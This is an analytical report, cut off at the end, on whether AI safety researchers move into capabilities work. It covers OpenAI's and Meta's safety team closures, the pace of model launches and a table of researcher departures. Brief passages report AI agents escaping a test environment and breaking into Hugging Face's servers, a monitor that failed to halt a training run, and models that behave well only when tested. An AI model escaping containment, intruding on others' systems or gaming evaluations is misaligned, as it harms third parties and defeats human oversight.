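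The Mechanize founders' move from Epoch AI is weak evidence that safety experience is a credential for capabilities jobs. Epoch AI mainly measures and forecasts AI progress, which can inform safety policy but isn't clearly safety work under the definition used here. The founders also didn't have to persuade a capabilities team to hire them, although their reputation may have helped them with investors. Their knowledge of what limits AI progress was probably more useful, because a company selling training tasks needs to know what models can't yet do. Mechanize is a better example of research skills that suit both safety and capabilities work, and of people who thought faster automation would be good.

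### Hiring records that would settle the question

The evidence does not support the claim that safety experience is mainly a credential for capabilities jobs among people who complete training fellowships. There is too little evidence to make any estimate for experienced safety researchers, because a few well-known careers can't show how common moves into capabilities work are. Labs could answer the question from their own records if they counted the right group.

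Suppose a lab hires 400 people for capabilities work in a year, and 40 of them have safety experience. Safety work is then a minor route into capabilities, accounting for 10% of hires. But if only 60 people left safety jobs that year, including those 40, then two-thirds of the leavers went into capabilities work. Critics and labs could each quote a correct percentage and reach opposite conclusions. Judging the credential claim also requires knowing how many people stayed in safety. If 1,000 did, the 40 would be about 4% of everyone who worked in safety that year.

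Labs could also separate skill from credential by comparing applicants for capabilities jobs with and without safety experience who got the same scores on coding and research tests. If those with safety experience still received more offers, managers would be giving weight to the experience itself or to the references that came with it. If they didn't, the credential would have little value, though safety research might still have helped them score well.

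According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, mentors score fellows on technical skill, research execution, safety knowledge and commitment to the mission. MATS could investigate fellows' motives by comparing those scores with the jobs they held two years later. If the fellows who joined capabilities teams had scored high on skill but lower than other fellows on commitment, some of them probably came for the credential. If they had scored as high on commitment as the others, a later offer or a change of mind would be a more likely explanation.

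## What happened to the members of safety teams that were closed or merged?

OpenAI closed three safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026, and in July 2026 it put its remaining safety teams under an executive who also oversees research. The heads of all three closed teams have since left the company. Some of the other members continued similar work on other teams, but OpenAI did not say where roughly 30 people went, so we can't tell from the closures alone how much safety work it lost. Meta reportedly moved most of its Responsible AI team to generative AI, which is a clearer example of staff moving to other work.

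### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 RLHF paper. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, much as people might one day have to control a machine more capable than themselves.

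Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024), the team would become part of broader research efforts. The Decoder described the new arrangement more narrowly, as general safety research, with co-founder John Schulman taking over.

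Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, came closest to giving an official reason when they replied to Leike's public criticisms. They said they wanted to put much more effort into testing models under development than into theories about how to make future ones safe. Leike's explanation was that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A Lawfare article went further and concluded that OpenAI had apparently stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously.

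These explanations are compatible, since a company that preferred testing current models would have had little reason to find new leaders for a team that studied future ones. But the explanations have different implications for the team's members. Someone who moved from research on future models to testing current ones would still be doing safety work, though not the kind Leike's team was set up to do.

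The best information about where people went comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024. In an interview for Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, he estimated that about 30 people at the company had worked on the safety of AGI and that about 16 remained by August. Goldman named eight people who had left since Leike and Sutskever did, including Schulman, who left after about three months in his new role.

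Kokotajlo's figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how many of the 14 people who left came from Superalignment. Leike and Sutskever were probably among the 14, in which case at most 12 of the 25 ordinary members left. If Kokotajlo counted the whole team, at least half of it was still at OpenAI three months after the closure. He said some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, but he did not say how many, or what the others were doing.

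He thought people had left because they were "individually giving up" as the company focused on products, though he couldn't speak for all of them. If so, OpenAI lost safety staff without any capabilities team making them a better offer. Leike and Schulman, for example, went to Anthropic to work on safety.

### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to that. The team's computing time came from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. When the team asked for extra time between revisions, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer,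 took part in the decisions.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The source gave three possible readings, which imply very different amounts for the team's first year:

| Reading of the promise | Due in the first year, as a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 |
|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 20% |
| 5% a year, adding up to 20% | 5% |
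| A little for three years, then most of it in the fourth | 1–2% |

According to a summary by Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. On the first two readings, OpenAI was far behind. On the third, it was on schedule, but most of the computing power would not have been due until the year beginning in July 2026. OpenAI closed the team after ten months and never had to provide that computing power.

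The promise concerned the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, but the New Yorker's figure may be a share of what it had later. If the company's total had doubled by then, 1% to 2% of the new total would be 2% to 4% of the old one. That is still below 5%, though this calculation doesn't account for the age of the hardware.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's problems began. Five said the problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and Altman soon returned. If they are right, the team may have suffered because its leader had failed to oust Altman. Another source said the team had lacked computing power from the start, which would mean OpenAI gave it too little even while the company's chief scientist was running it. All the sources were anonymous, and people from a disappointed team may exaggerate how badly the company treated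 them, but OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do. As in the earlier example of Chloe, such a shortage can make researchers leave for a capabilities team or another company's safety team, even if nobody's pay changes.

### AGI Readiness

AGI Readiness, which OpenAI closed in October 2024, worked mainly on policy, studying how the company and society should prepare for AGI. Miles Brundage, who led it, announced the closure along with his own resignation after more than six years at OpenAI. He said the company would distribute the staff among other teams. News reports of the closure didn't give the team's size.

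Meyer's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024) reports that the economic research group went to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage did not say where the others would go, and Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reported only that other teams would absorb them.

OpenAI's statement wished Brundage well but gave no reason for closing the team. Brundage said the company had placed increasing restrictions on what he could publish. He also thought people would take warnings about AI more seriously from a nonprofit, because they often dismiss a company's warnings as hype. Meyer saw the closure as another sign that OpenAI was paying less attention to safety, and suggested that losing the economists to Chatterji may have finally led Brundage to leave, though Brundage himself didn't say so. He still encouraged people to work at OpenAI, provided they took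 seriously how their actions would affect its culture.

Moving the economists probably had little effect on the amount of safety work, because research on AI's economic effects mostly falls outside this report's definition of safety work. The effect of moving the policy researchers is harder to judge. One who had worked closely with Brundage left soon after the closure, telling colleagues that they couldn't see a place to continue this kind of work at OpenAI. The company could therefore offer everyone on a closed team another job and still lose the team's research.

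### Mission Alignment

OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it early in 2026. It moved the team's seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became the company's "chief futurist" and planned to study how the world would change. He resigned about five months later, in July 2026.

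It isn't clear that OpenAI's mission alignment team was a safety team in the same sense as Superalignment. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quoted OpenAI's description, which was about making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But Platformer reported that OpenAI had created the team to promote its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Data Phoenix said the team helped explain that mission to employees and the public, and checked that the company's internal operations were consistent with it. Promoting a mission is closer to communications than to research on how models behave.

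An OpenAI spokesperson called the change a routine reorganisation and told Ropek that the members were doing similar work elsewhere in the company, but could not say where. If their old work was mostly communications, the closure would have removed very little safety research. If some of them had been studying how to keep models aligned, the effect on safety research would depend heavily on which teams they joined.

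### The July 2026 merger

Johannes Heidecke had run safety systems at OpenAI since 2024, where his responsibilities included aligning its models and testing them for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, and Heidecke left the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, which drew on a report in Wired, said that Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent head.

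The members of these teams got a new chain of command, but nothing in the announcement implied that they would stop doing safety work. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that Jain had already led safety teams at the company. Glaese also had a safety background, as OpenAI's head of alignment.

But more may have changed below the top level. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, Wired later reported a messy reorganisation of the teams that oversee alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by August. Several commercial executives left in the same period, and one of Axios' sources saw the departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Axios did not report how many ordinary safety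 researchers changed jobs or left.

### Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team tests whether new models could cause catastrophes, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, and works out how to prevent them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff on existing teams. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed, with separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

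After hearing from OpenAI, Engadget apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) for repeating the claim. It understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

In both accounts, senior people are in charge of separate subjects, and Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether those people and their staff still form a team. An outsider could judge this better by knowing whether they share a budget and whether one person is responsible for the overall assessment of each model.

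Constantin's main concern was that no single team now saw all the findings. Suppose one group finds that a model is good at breaking into computers, and another finds that it is good at improving AI systems. Each result might be tolerable alone, but a model that could break into a data centre and use the chips there to improve itself would be much more dangerous. Jain could put the results together, since all three leaders report to her, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety systems.

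The report was more alarming because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and, earlier in July, its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reportedly called the reorganisation part of a streamlining process. But neither account describes anyone moving from preparedness to capabilities or product work.

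### Meta's Responsible AI team

In 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team and reportedly moved most of the members to generative AI work. This is the only closure described here in which most of the members reportedly went to a part of the company that builds models or products.

It supports the claim that employers reassign safety staff to other work, but with two reservations. First, responsible AI often covers fairness and privacy as well as the risks of advanced AI, so some members may not have been doing safety work before they moved. Second, generative AI groups need people to make their models behave well, so a researcher who moved to one could have stayed in safety work by studying harmful answers, though moving there to build a better image generator would have meant leaving it.

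### Known and unknown destinations

The table shows where members of each team reportedly went. It has no column for the economists from AGI Readiness, who moved to the chief economist's group.

| Team | Another safety team | Product or capabilities work | Left the company | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2024 (two leaders and about 25 members) | Some, number not given | None reported | Both leaders, and probably several members | Most of the 25 |
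| AGI Readiness, 2024 (size not given) | None reported | None reported | Brundage and at least one close colleague | Everyone else except the economists |
| Mission Alignment, 2026 (six or seven) | None confirmed | None reported | Achiam, in July 2026 | Nearly everyone else |
| Teams under Heidecke, 2026 (size not given) | Teams continued under Glaese | None reported | Heidecke | Any individual moves |
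| Preparedness, 2026 (size not given) | Staff appear to have continued under Jain | None reported | None reported | Scandinaro's next role |
| Meta Responsible AI, 2023 (size not given) | None reported | Most, in generative AI | None reported | The rest |

OpenAI announced new jobs for about 32 people from the two closed teams whose size is known, without saying which teams they would join. That figure probably includes some people who left OpenAI soon afterwards and could be traced, and it excludes everyone from AGI Readiness, so the number of people whose destinations are unknown could be higher or lower.

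The blanks under product and capabilities work are weak evidence that no members moved into that work. Journalists report when a team closes and its leader resigns, but rarely what an ordinary member is doing six months later. The member may also have signed an agreement not to discuss it. When Superalignment closed, OpenAI's departing employees risked losing their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he regretted this and would change it.

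### Does closing a team reduce safety work?

When a safety team closes, it loses its name, its leader's post and usually its separate budget, but its members may continue doing safety work. Superalignment and Mission Alignment had 32 members between them, and the closures alone don't show how many of them left safety work. Kokotajlo's remark about people doing similar projects rules out all 32 having left. The resignations from OpenAI make it unlikely that all 32 continued in safety there, but they could all still be in the field, since those who resigned may have taken safety jobs elsewhere.

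Counting only the people who leave safety work can also miss partial losses. Suppose a lab closes a safety team of 20. Ten members join other safety teams, six join a product team where they spend half their time on safety, and four move to capabilities work. Only four people have left safety work completely, but the lab has lost the equivalent of seven full-time safety researchers, because the six on the product team now do the safety work of three.

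Closing or merging a team can also change the kind of safety research its members do. Superalignment studied systems that didn't yet exist, while Altman and Brockman wanted more testing of existing models. If all 25 members had moved to testing, OpenAI would have had as many safety researchers as before but far less research on superintelligence. Whether that is a loss depends on how soon superintelligent systems arrive and how much researchers can learn about them from current models.

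The evidence is mixed on how much long-term research OpenAI still does. When the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may not have recognised the phrase. OpenAI's 2026 job advertisements show that it was still hiring for safety after it closed the three teams, but not whether it has more or fewer safety researchers than in 2023.

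Employers decided to close these teams, so the closures are relevant to whether companies reassign safety researchers to capabilities work, but they provide little evidence about whether competitive hiring attracts researchers to it. OpenAI certainly moved people to different teams, but without their new job descriptions, nobody outside the company can tell how many also moved to a different kind of work.

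### Should safety teams be separate from research?

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July 2026 merger by saying that faster training and more frequent releases had made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Gizmodo, which quoted part of his explanation, suggested that the repeated reorganisations might just reflect an immature industry still working out where safety checks belong. It saw no direct evidence that OpenAI was using Chen's argument as an excuse to cut those checks.

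To illustrate Chen's reasoning, suppose a lab's safety tests take three weeks. If the lab releases a model every six months, it has plenty of time to test each one and fix what it finds. If it releases one every six weeks, the same tests take up half the time between releases, so the lab has to test during training, and the testers need to know what the researchers are planning. A similar problem existed before the merger. According to sources Meyer cited, OpenAI gave its staff only nine days to test GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

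Critics object that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less power to delay a product, than one that reports separately. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a 2026 newsletter article, notes that Glaese reports to Chen. A safety researcher who wants to delay a model must therefore persuade people who are also responsible for finishing it. Glaese's background in alignment may make her more sympathetic to a request to delay, but she has to balance it against her research goals, and her successor may have a different background.

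Superalignment's history weakens both the case for separate safety teams and the case for merging them into research. It was a separate team that had been publicly promised resources, yet the vice president of research still turned down its requests for chips. Separation is therefore worth little unless a team controls its own budget or has a leader with enough influence to defend it. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with that influence. But the episode also shows that research managers can deny safety work the computing power it requests, and the merger gives them more control over that decision.

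The critics' worries grew in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. It said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was part of his job.

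The three feared that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly. If it does, the company's safety staff will have less influence, whichever team they work in. But the case is weak evidence about the merger itself, because OpenAI could have fired the same people under the old structure and hasn't published what they shared or which rules they broke.

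OpenAI's own launch records would be much better evidence. They could show how long before each release safety staff got access to the model, how often they recommended a delay, and who overruled them when the company went ahead. The numbers would need careful reading, as in this invented example:

| | Six months before the merger | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Models released | 10 | 10 |
| Delays recommended by safety staff | 6 | 2 |
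| Delays the company agreed to | 3 | 2 |

After the merger, safety staff make far fewer recommendations, and the company accepts all of them instead of half. This may be the success Chen hoped for, if staff fixed most problems during training. But they may instead have stopped raising problems because they expected their managers to say no.

Faults found after release would help distinguish these explanations. If safety staff are fixing problems earlier, users and independent evaluators should find fewer serious faults in the released models, and training records should include more changes requested by the safety team. If staff are keeping quiet, outsiders should find more faults. More capable models may have more serious faults under either arrangement, so it would also help to compare the results with those from a lab that kept its safety teams separate over the same period.

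## Are safety staff given other work while their team continues?

Two heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team moved to other jobs at the company while the team continued, one to reasoning research in 2024 and the other to recruiting in 2025. Safety researchers' work can also change without a reassignment. If a lab releases models more often, its safety team may have to spend more time testing and documenting them and less on research. This could affect far more people than reassignments, but labs don't publish how their safety staff divide their time.

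### The heads of Preparedness

Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, was OpenAI's first head of Preparedness. In July 2024 the company moved him to a research job on reasoning, a model's ability to work through a problem in steps. It said he would still work on AI safety. Better reasoning makes a model more capable, so the job looks like capabilities work if judged by its main aim. But reasoning models write out the chains of thought that OpenAI's safety staff monitor for misbehaviour, so some of the research could have served safety too.

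Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who took over from Madry, gave up the role in 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. He later moved to recruiting, which is neither safety nor capabilities work, and its effect depends on whom he recruits. Someone who leaves a safety team and then recruits five good researchers for it has probably helped safety work.

These moves took a leader away from the team but did not necessarily shrink it, because OpenAI could appoint a replacement. If the replacement comes from another safety team, that team then has a vacancy, and the number of people in safety work recovers only when someone joins from outside the field.

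Team heads are a poor sample of safety staff. A company may want experienced managers like them in many different jobs, and reporters notice when they move. Two moves from the same post at OpenAI can't show how often it reassigns ordinary researchers, let alone how often Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta or xAI does.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a manager or the employee proposed a transfer. If Madry asked to work on reasoning because he found it more interesting, his move fits the attraction claim better than the reassignment claim.

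### Loans and moves in the other direction

Some reassignments are temporary and don't appear in anyone's job history. For example, Ethan Perez and most of his safety team at Anthropic spent two weeks helping the pretraining team before the launch of Claude 3 Opus. Two weeks is about 4% of a working year. If this happened before six launches a year, the team would lose about a quarter of its time to capabilities work, but its members would all still be listed as safety researchers. This reassignment was a response to a crisis, so it may have been unusual.

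People also move into safety work within a lab. John Schulman helped lead the development of ChatGPT, then took charge of OpenAI's safety research when Superalignment closed.

Staff move more regularly from ordinary engineering to putting safety research into products. MATS Research found in its interviews that frontier labs treat this as a separate job from safety research. Researchers test new ideas, and implementation engineers make them work in a system that millions of people use. An engineer who reduces a model's harmful answers must avoid making it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right.

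The labs' preference for their own engineers in these jobs is some evidence that they don't routinely move safety researchers to product work. But the interviews describe how labs divide up jobs, and a researcher may still spend many weeks on work outside the job description.

### How frequent releases use up a team's time

Each new model creates several tasks for safety staff:

1. They test it for dangerous abilities, and for ways in which users could get around its safeguards.
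2. They help to fix the problems they find, then repeat some of the tests, because a fix for one problem can cause another.
3. They write a safety report, often called a system card, which the company publishes with the model.
4. After the launch, they deal with failures that only appear once large numbers of people use the model.

Suppose a team of ten people works 48 weeks a year, or 480 person-weeks. Each launch takes 80 person-weeks: 35 for testing, 25 for fixes and retesting, 10 for the report and 10 for problems after release.

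| Launches a year | Person-weeks spent on launches | Person-weeks left for research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 | 320 |
| 4 | 320 | 160 |
| 6 | 480 | 0 |

If each launch occupies a ten-person safety team for two months, going from two launches a year to four cuts the team's research time from eight months to four, and six launches leave none. The lab has reassigned nobody, and the team has the same name, staff and budget, so an outsider counting safety researchers would find ten in every case.

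Research is likely to be postponed before launch tests are, because a launch has a date and a research project usually doesn't. The whole company notices when the tests are late, but nobody may complain if a study of how models deceive people is three months late.

The lab could hire more people, but the team would need about 17 members instead of ten to handle six launches and keep the original 320 person-weeks of research. The lab could then truthfully announce that its safety team had grown by 70%, although the team would be doing no more research than before.

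Automation could also help. If software cut the work for each launch from 80 person-weeks to 40, the original ten people could handle six launches and still have half their time for research. According to MATS Research, teams at frontier labs increasingly let AI agents write entire features, and some said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. But experienced engineers got much more out of the agents than junior engineers did, who often accepted badly designed code. Automated testing may therefore still need senior staff, who are the hardest to hire.

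A lab can also protect researchers by giving launches to a separate group. In the example, five people might do only launch work and five only research. The launch group's 240 person-weeks a year are exactly enough for three launches. Six launches would take twice that, so the lab would have to find more engineers, do less testing or borrow the researchers.

The figures in this example are invented, and real launches vary. A team can reuse most of the previous model's tests for a small update, but may need entirely new ones for a much more capable model. An extra launch will also strain a team much more if it already spends most of its time on launches.

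### David Robinson's account of OpenAI

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years at the company. He had helped draft its framework for managing catastrophic risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care (quoted in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026).

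Twelve launches in three and a half years averages one every three and a half months. The reports evidently took a lot of work, because Robinson was still advertising for a safety transparency editor on 10 September, less than a month before his resignation became public. The advertisement is mentioned in 华尔街见闻's Chinese account of the essay, *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, which also reports him saying that staff were so busy with the next deadline that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes.

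He wanted two large changes, neither of which a team can make in the weeks between two launches. He thought labs should work more like nuclear power stations, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing a reactor meltdown. He also wanted researchers to find a way to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger ones.

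OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the same week, the company shelved the launch of a model called Astra after the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests. Testing before a launch can therefore change what a company does.

Robinson's account is first-hand and covers many launches, but it gives no figures for how staff spent their hours. His own job was tied to launches, so he may have seen more of the rush than a colleague on a long research project did. He was also explaining why he had resigned, and people who stayed might describe the same years differently. His account supports the idea that launches leave safety staff little time to rethink how the company works, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took researchers off other projects to prepare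 launches.

### What safety papers are about

Published research has also moved towards testing and constraining models. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. The study's main subject was how rarely safety research deals with racism against Black people, but it also recorded the topic of each of the 2,182 papers it classed as safety research. The table gives the shares for three sets of topics, with the approximate number of papers that each share represents:

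| Topic | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding of models | 56% (19 papers) | 33% (417 papers) |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% (6 papers) | 60% (about 770 papers) |
| Agent foundations, the most theoretical topic | 18% (6 papers) | 1% (8 papers) |
| All safety papers, including other topics | 34 papers | 1,282 papers |

None of these topics shrank. Conferences accepted about 22 times as many papers on understanding models in 2025 as in 2020, and even agent foundations had slightly more. Their shares fell because research on attacking and constraining models grew much faster. Silva links this faster growth to the arrival of chatbots, which gave researchers a widely used product to test.

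The 2020 shares are also imprecise because they are based on only 34 papers. Moving three papers from one topic to another would change a share by about nine percentage points. The sorting seems fairly reliable, since a second language model put 85% of a sample of the papers in the same topic group.

The label "capability control" is misleading, because every paper in that group is about alignment training, or training models to behave as intended. Over the six years, a third of the papers in the categories that grew to 60% are about alignment training. Much of this work is close to what Christiano and his colleagues began with RLHF, and a researcher who took it up would still be working on alignment rather than routine product testing.

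These figures count publications, not working time, and they don't separate labs from universities. A university researcher may have switched to jailbreaks because chatbots are easy to study, without any pressure from an employer or a launch date. The study also leaves out preprints and company reports, so it misses the system cards that record much of the labs' testing. A safety researcher who spent all of 2025 preparing launches might not appear in it. The change in topics is consistent with released products now shaping safety research, but it can't show that faster releases caused the change inside labs.

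### Is release work a loss for safety?

Many people would object to treating this shift as a loss. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities and reporting the results are both safety work under the definition used here. Maintaining a released product's safeguards counts as product work, but those safeguards can still prevent a great deal of harm.

Suppose people have a billion conversations a week with a chatbot, and one in a million gives somebody real help with a crime, for a total of 1,000 crimes a week. A safeguard that stops half of them prevents 26,000 a year, starting on the day the company installs it. A long research project might have only one chance in a thousand of preventing a future catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the project saves 1,000 lives on average. Reasonable people could disagree about which is worth more, because the answer depends on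 how serious the crimes are and on a probability that nobody can measure.

Recent failures strengthen the case for practical work. According to 华尔街见闻, Robinson described an incident after the Hugging Face break-in when OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but didn't stop it. Staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. A monitor that could halt training automatically would have avoided that delay, and building one is mainly engineering.

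The case for long-term research is that tests and safeguards mostly deal with failures people already know how to look for. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every check before launch, no matter how often the checks were repeated. Finding out what such a model would do unobserved takes long-term research, which is the easiest kind to postpone.

Companies also have commercial reasons to pay for safeguards, since a chatbot that helps criminals brings lawsuits and bad publicity. If a safety researcher refused to work on them, the company would probably find an engineer who would. It has less reason to replace a researcher who stops studying problems that may not appear for years. Moving an hour from that research to safeguards may therefore reduce safety overall, even if safeguards prevent more harm than the research does, because someone else would have built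 them.

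## Where do safety researchers go when they change employer?

Most of the well-known researchers who have left safety posts since 2024 took another safety job, judging by the moves that are public. Of the 28 people counted here, 17 stayed in safety work, two went to companies that build new models and one left AI. The next jobs of the other eight are unclear. OpenAI lost the most people and Anthropic gained the most. Those who publicly explained why they left mostly wrote about trust, the pace of AI progress and the need for outside scrutiny, not pay. Independent evaluators have trouble hiring, but there is little evidence that labs are hiring away most of their staff.

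### Twenty-eight departures since 2024

The list covers people who left a post in safety research, evaluation or governance after the start of 2024 and were named in press reports or public announcements. It counts only their first job after leaving. Most destinations come from announcements by the researchers or their new employers, and a few come from affiliations on later papers.

| Person | Post left | Year | Next post | Type of move |
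|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | 2024 | Anthropic | Safety at a lab |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | 2024 | Anthropic | Safety at a lab |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | OpenAI | 2024 | Anthropic | Safety at a lab |
| Collin Burns | OpenAI | 2024 | Anthropic | Safety at a lab |
| Jonathan Uesato | OpenAI | 2024 | Anthropic | Safety at a lab |
| Andrea Vallone | OpenAI | 2025 | Anthropic | Safety at a lab |
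| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic | 2026 | OpenAI | Safety at a lab |
| Tomek Korbak | UK AI Security Institute | 2025 or 2026 | OpenAI | Safety at a lab |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research, an evaluator | 2025 or 2026 | OpenAI | Safety at a lab |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | 2026 | METR | Safety outside the labs |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | 2026 | METR | Safety outside the labs |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | 2024 | AVERI, a nonprofit he founded | Safety outside the labs |
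| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | 2024 | AI Futures Project, a nonprofit | Safety outside the labs |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | 2024 | UK AI Security Institute | Safety outside the labs |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | Safety outside the labs |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI | 2024 | Independent research | Safety outside the labs |
| Richard Ngo | OpenAI | 2024 | Independent research | Safety outside the labs |
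| Lilian Weng | OpenAI | 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab | Capabilities |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | Capabilities |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | 2026 | Planned to study poetry | Outside the field |

The eight people with unclear destinations all left OpenAI. Goldman named Jeffrey Wu, Steven Bills and Yuri Burda among the 2024 departures but did not say where they went. Todor Markov went to Anthropic, but possibly not to a safety team. Axios did not name new employers for Johannes Heidecke, Sandhini Agarwal or Joshua Achiam, who left in 2026. David Robinson's next job is unclear.

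Sutskever is the hardest person to classify. He co-founded Safe Superintelligence a month after leaving OpenAI, and the company said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping its safety work ahead. The table lists his move under capabilities work because the company intends to build a superintelligent system, though Sutskever would probably call it safety work.

Nine of the 28 researchers went to safety jobs at labs and eight to safety work elsewhere. Together they make up 85% of the 20 whose destinations are known. Two of the 20 (10%) went into capabilities work. The share of all 28 who did so is between 7%, if none of the eight unclear cases went into capabilities work, and 36%, if all eight did.

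Even the wider range is weak evidence about safety researchers in general, because the list is made up of newsworthy people. Twenty of the 28 left OpenAI, which reporters watch closely, and many were team leaders. Someone who moves from a safety team at Google DeepMind to a pretraining team at Meta may do nothing more public than update a LinkedIn profile. People who publish a warning about AI when they leave are also unlikely to go straight to a rival's capabilities team. For both reasons, the true share going into capabilities work is probably higher than the share on the list.

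News coverage also mixes safety researchers with other people who resign over safety. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got more attention than most of the departures in the table, but he was a capabilities researcher. He had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to his statement, which is reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026).

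### Moves between OpenAI and Anthropic

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and announced about two weeks later that he was joining Anthropic. He said he would work on supervising models that are too capable for people to check directly, on using weak models to train stronger ones, and on automating alignment research. These had been the main subjects of OpenAI's Superalignment team, so the move did not change his research programme.

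Kirchner, Burns and Uesato also went to Anthropic to work on alignment. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported another departure in July 2026, after several OpenAI staff had moved to Anthropic. Researchers who want to keep working together may follow a leader they trust, as Nick Joseph did when OpenAI's earlier safety leaders founded Anthropic. If so, five people leaving for the same company are weaker evidence of a general trend than five who decided separately.

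Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in January 2026 and joined the alignment team under Leike. At OpenAI she had led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users who show signs of mental distress or become emotionally dependent on it. That work was closer to a released product than Leike's had been at OpenAI, so her move may have taken her further into long-term safety research.

Dylan Scandinaro worked on safety at Anthropic before OpenAI made him head of Preparedness in February 2026. OpenAI had advertised the job at $555,000 a year plus shares, more than most of the safety salaries described earlier. His move is a plausible case of a rival's offer attracting a safety researcher, though the advertised salary doesn't show that he moved for the money. The new job was also in safety, and he held it for about half a year.

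These moves didn't change the number of people in safety work, but they changed which models those people could study. A researcher at Anthropic can examine Claude while it is still in training, but can test OpenAI's models only as an outsider. If most of the best alignment researchers gathered at one company, other labs' models could get less scrutiny even if none of those researchers left the field. That would matter most for a lab with many users or weak safeguards.

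### Lilian Weng and Thinking Machines Lab

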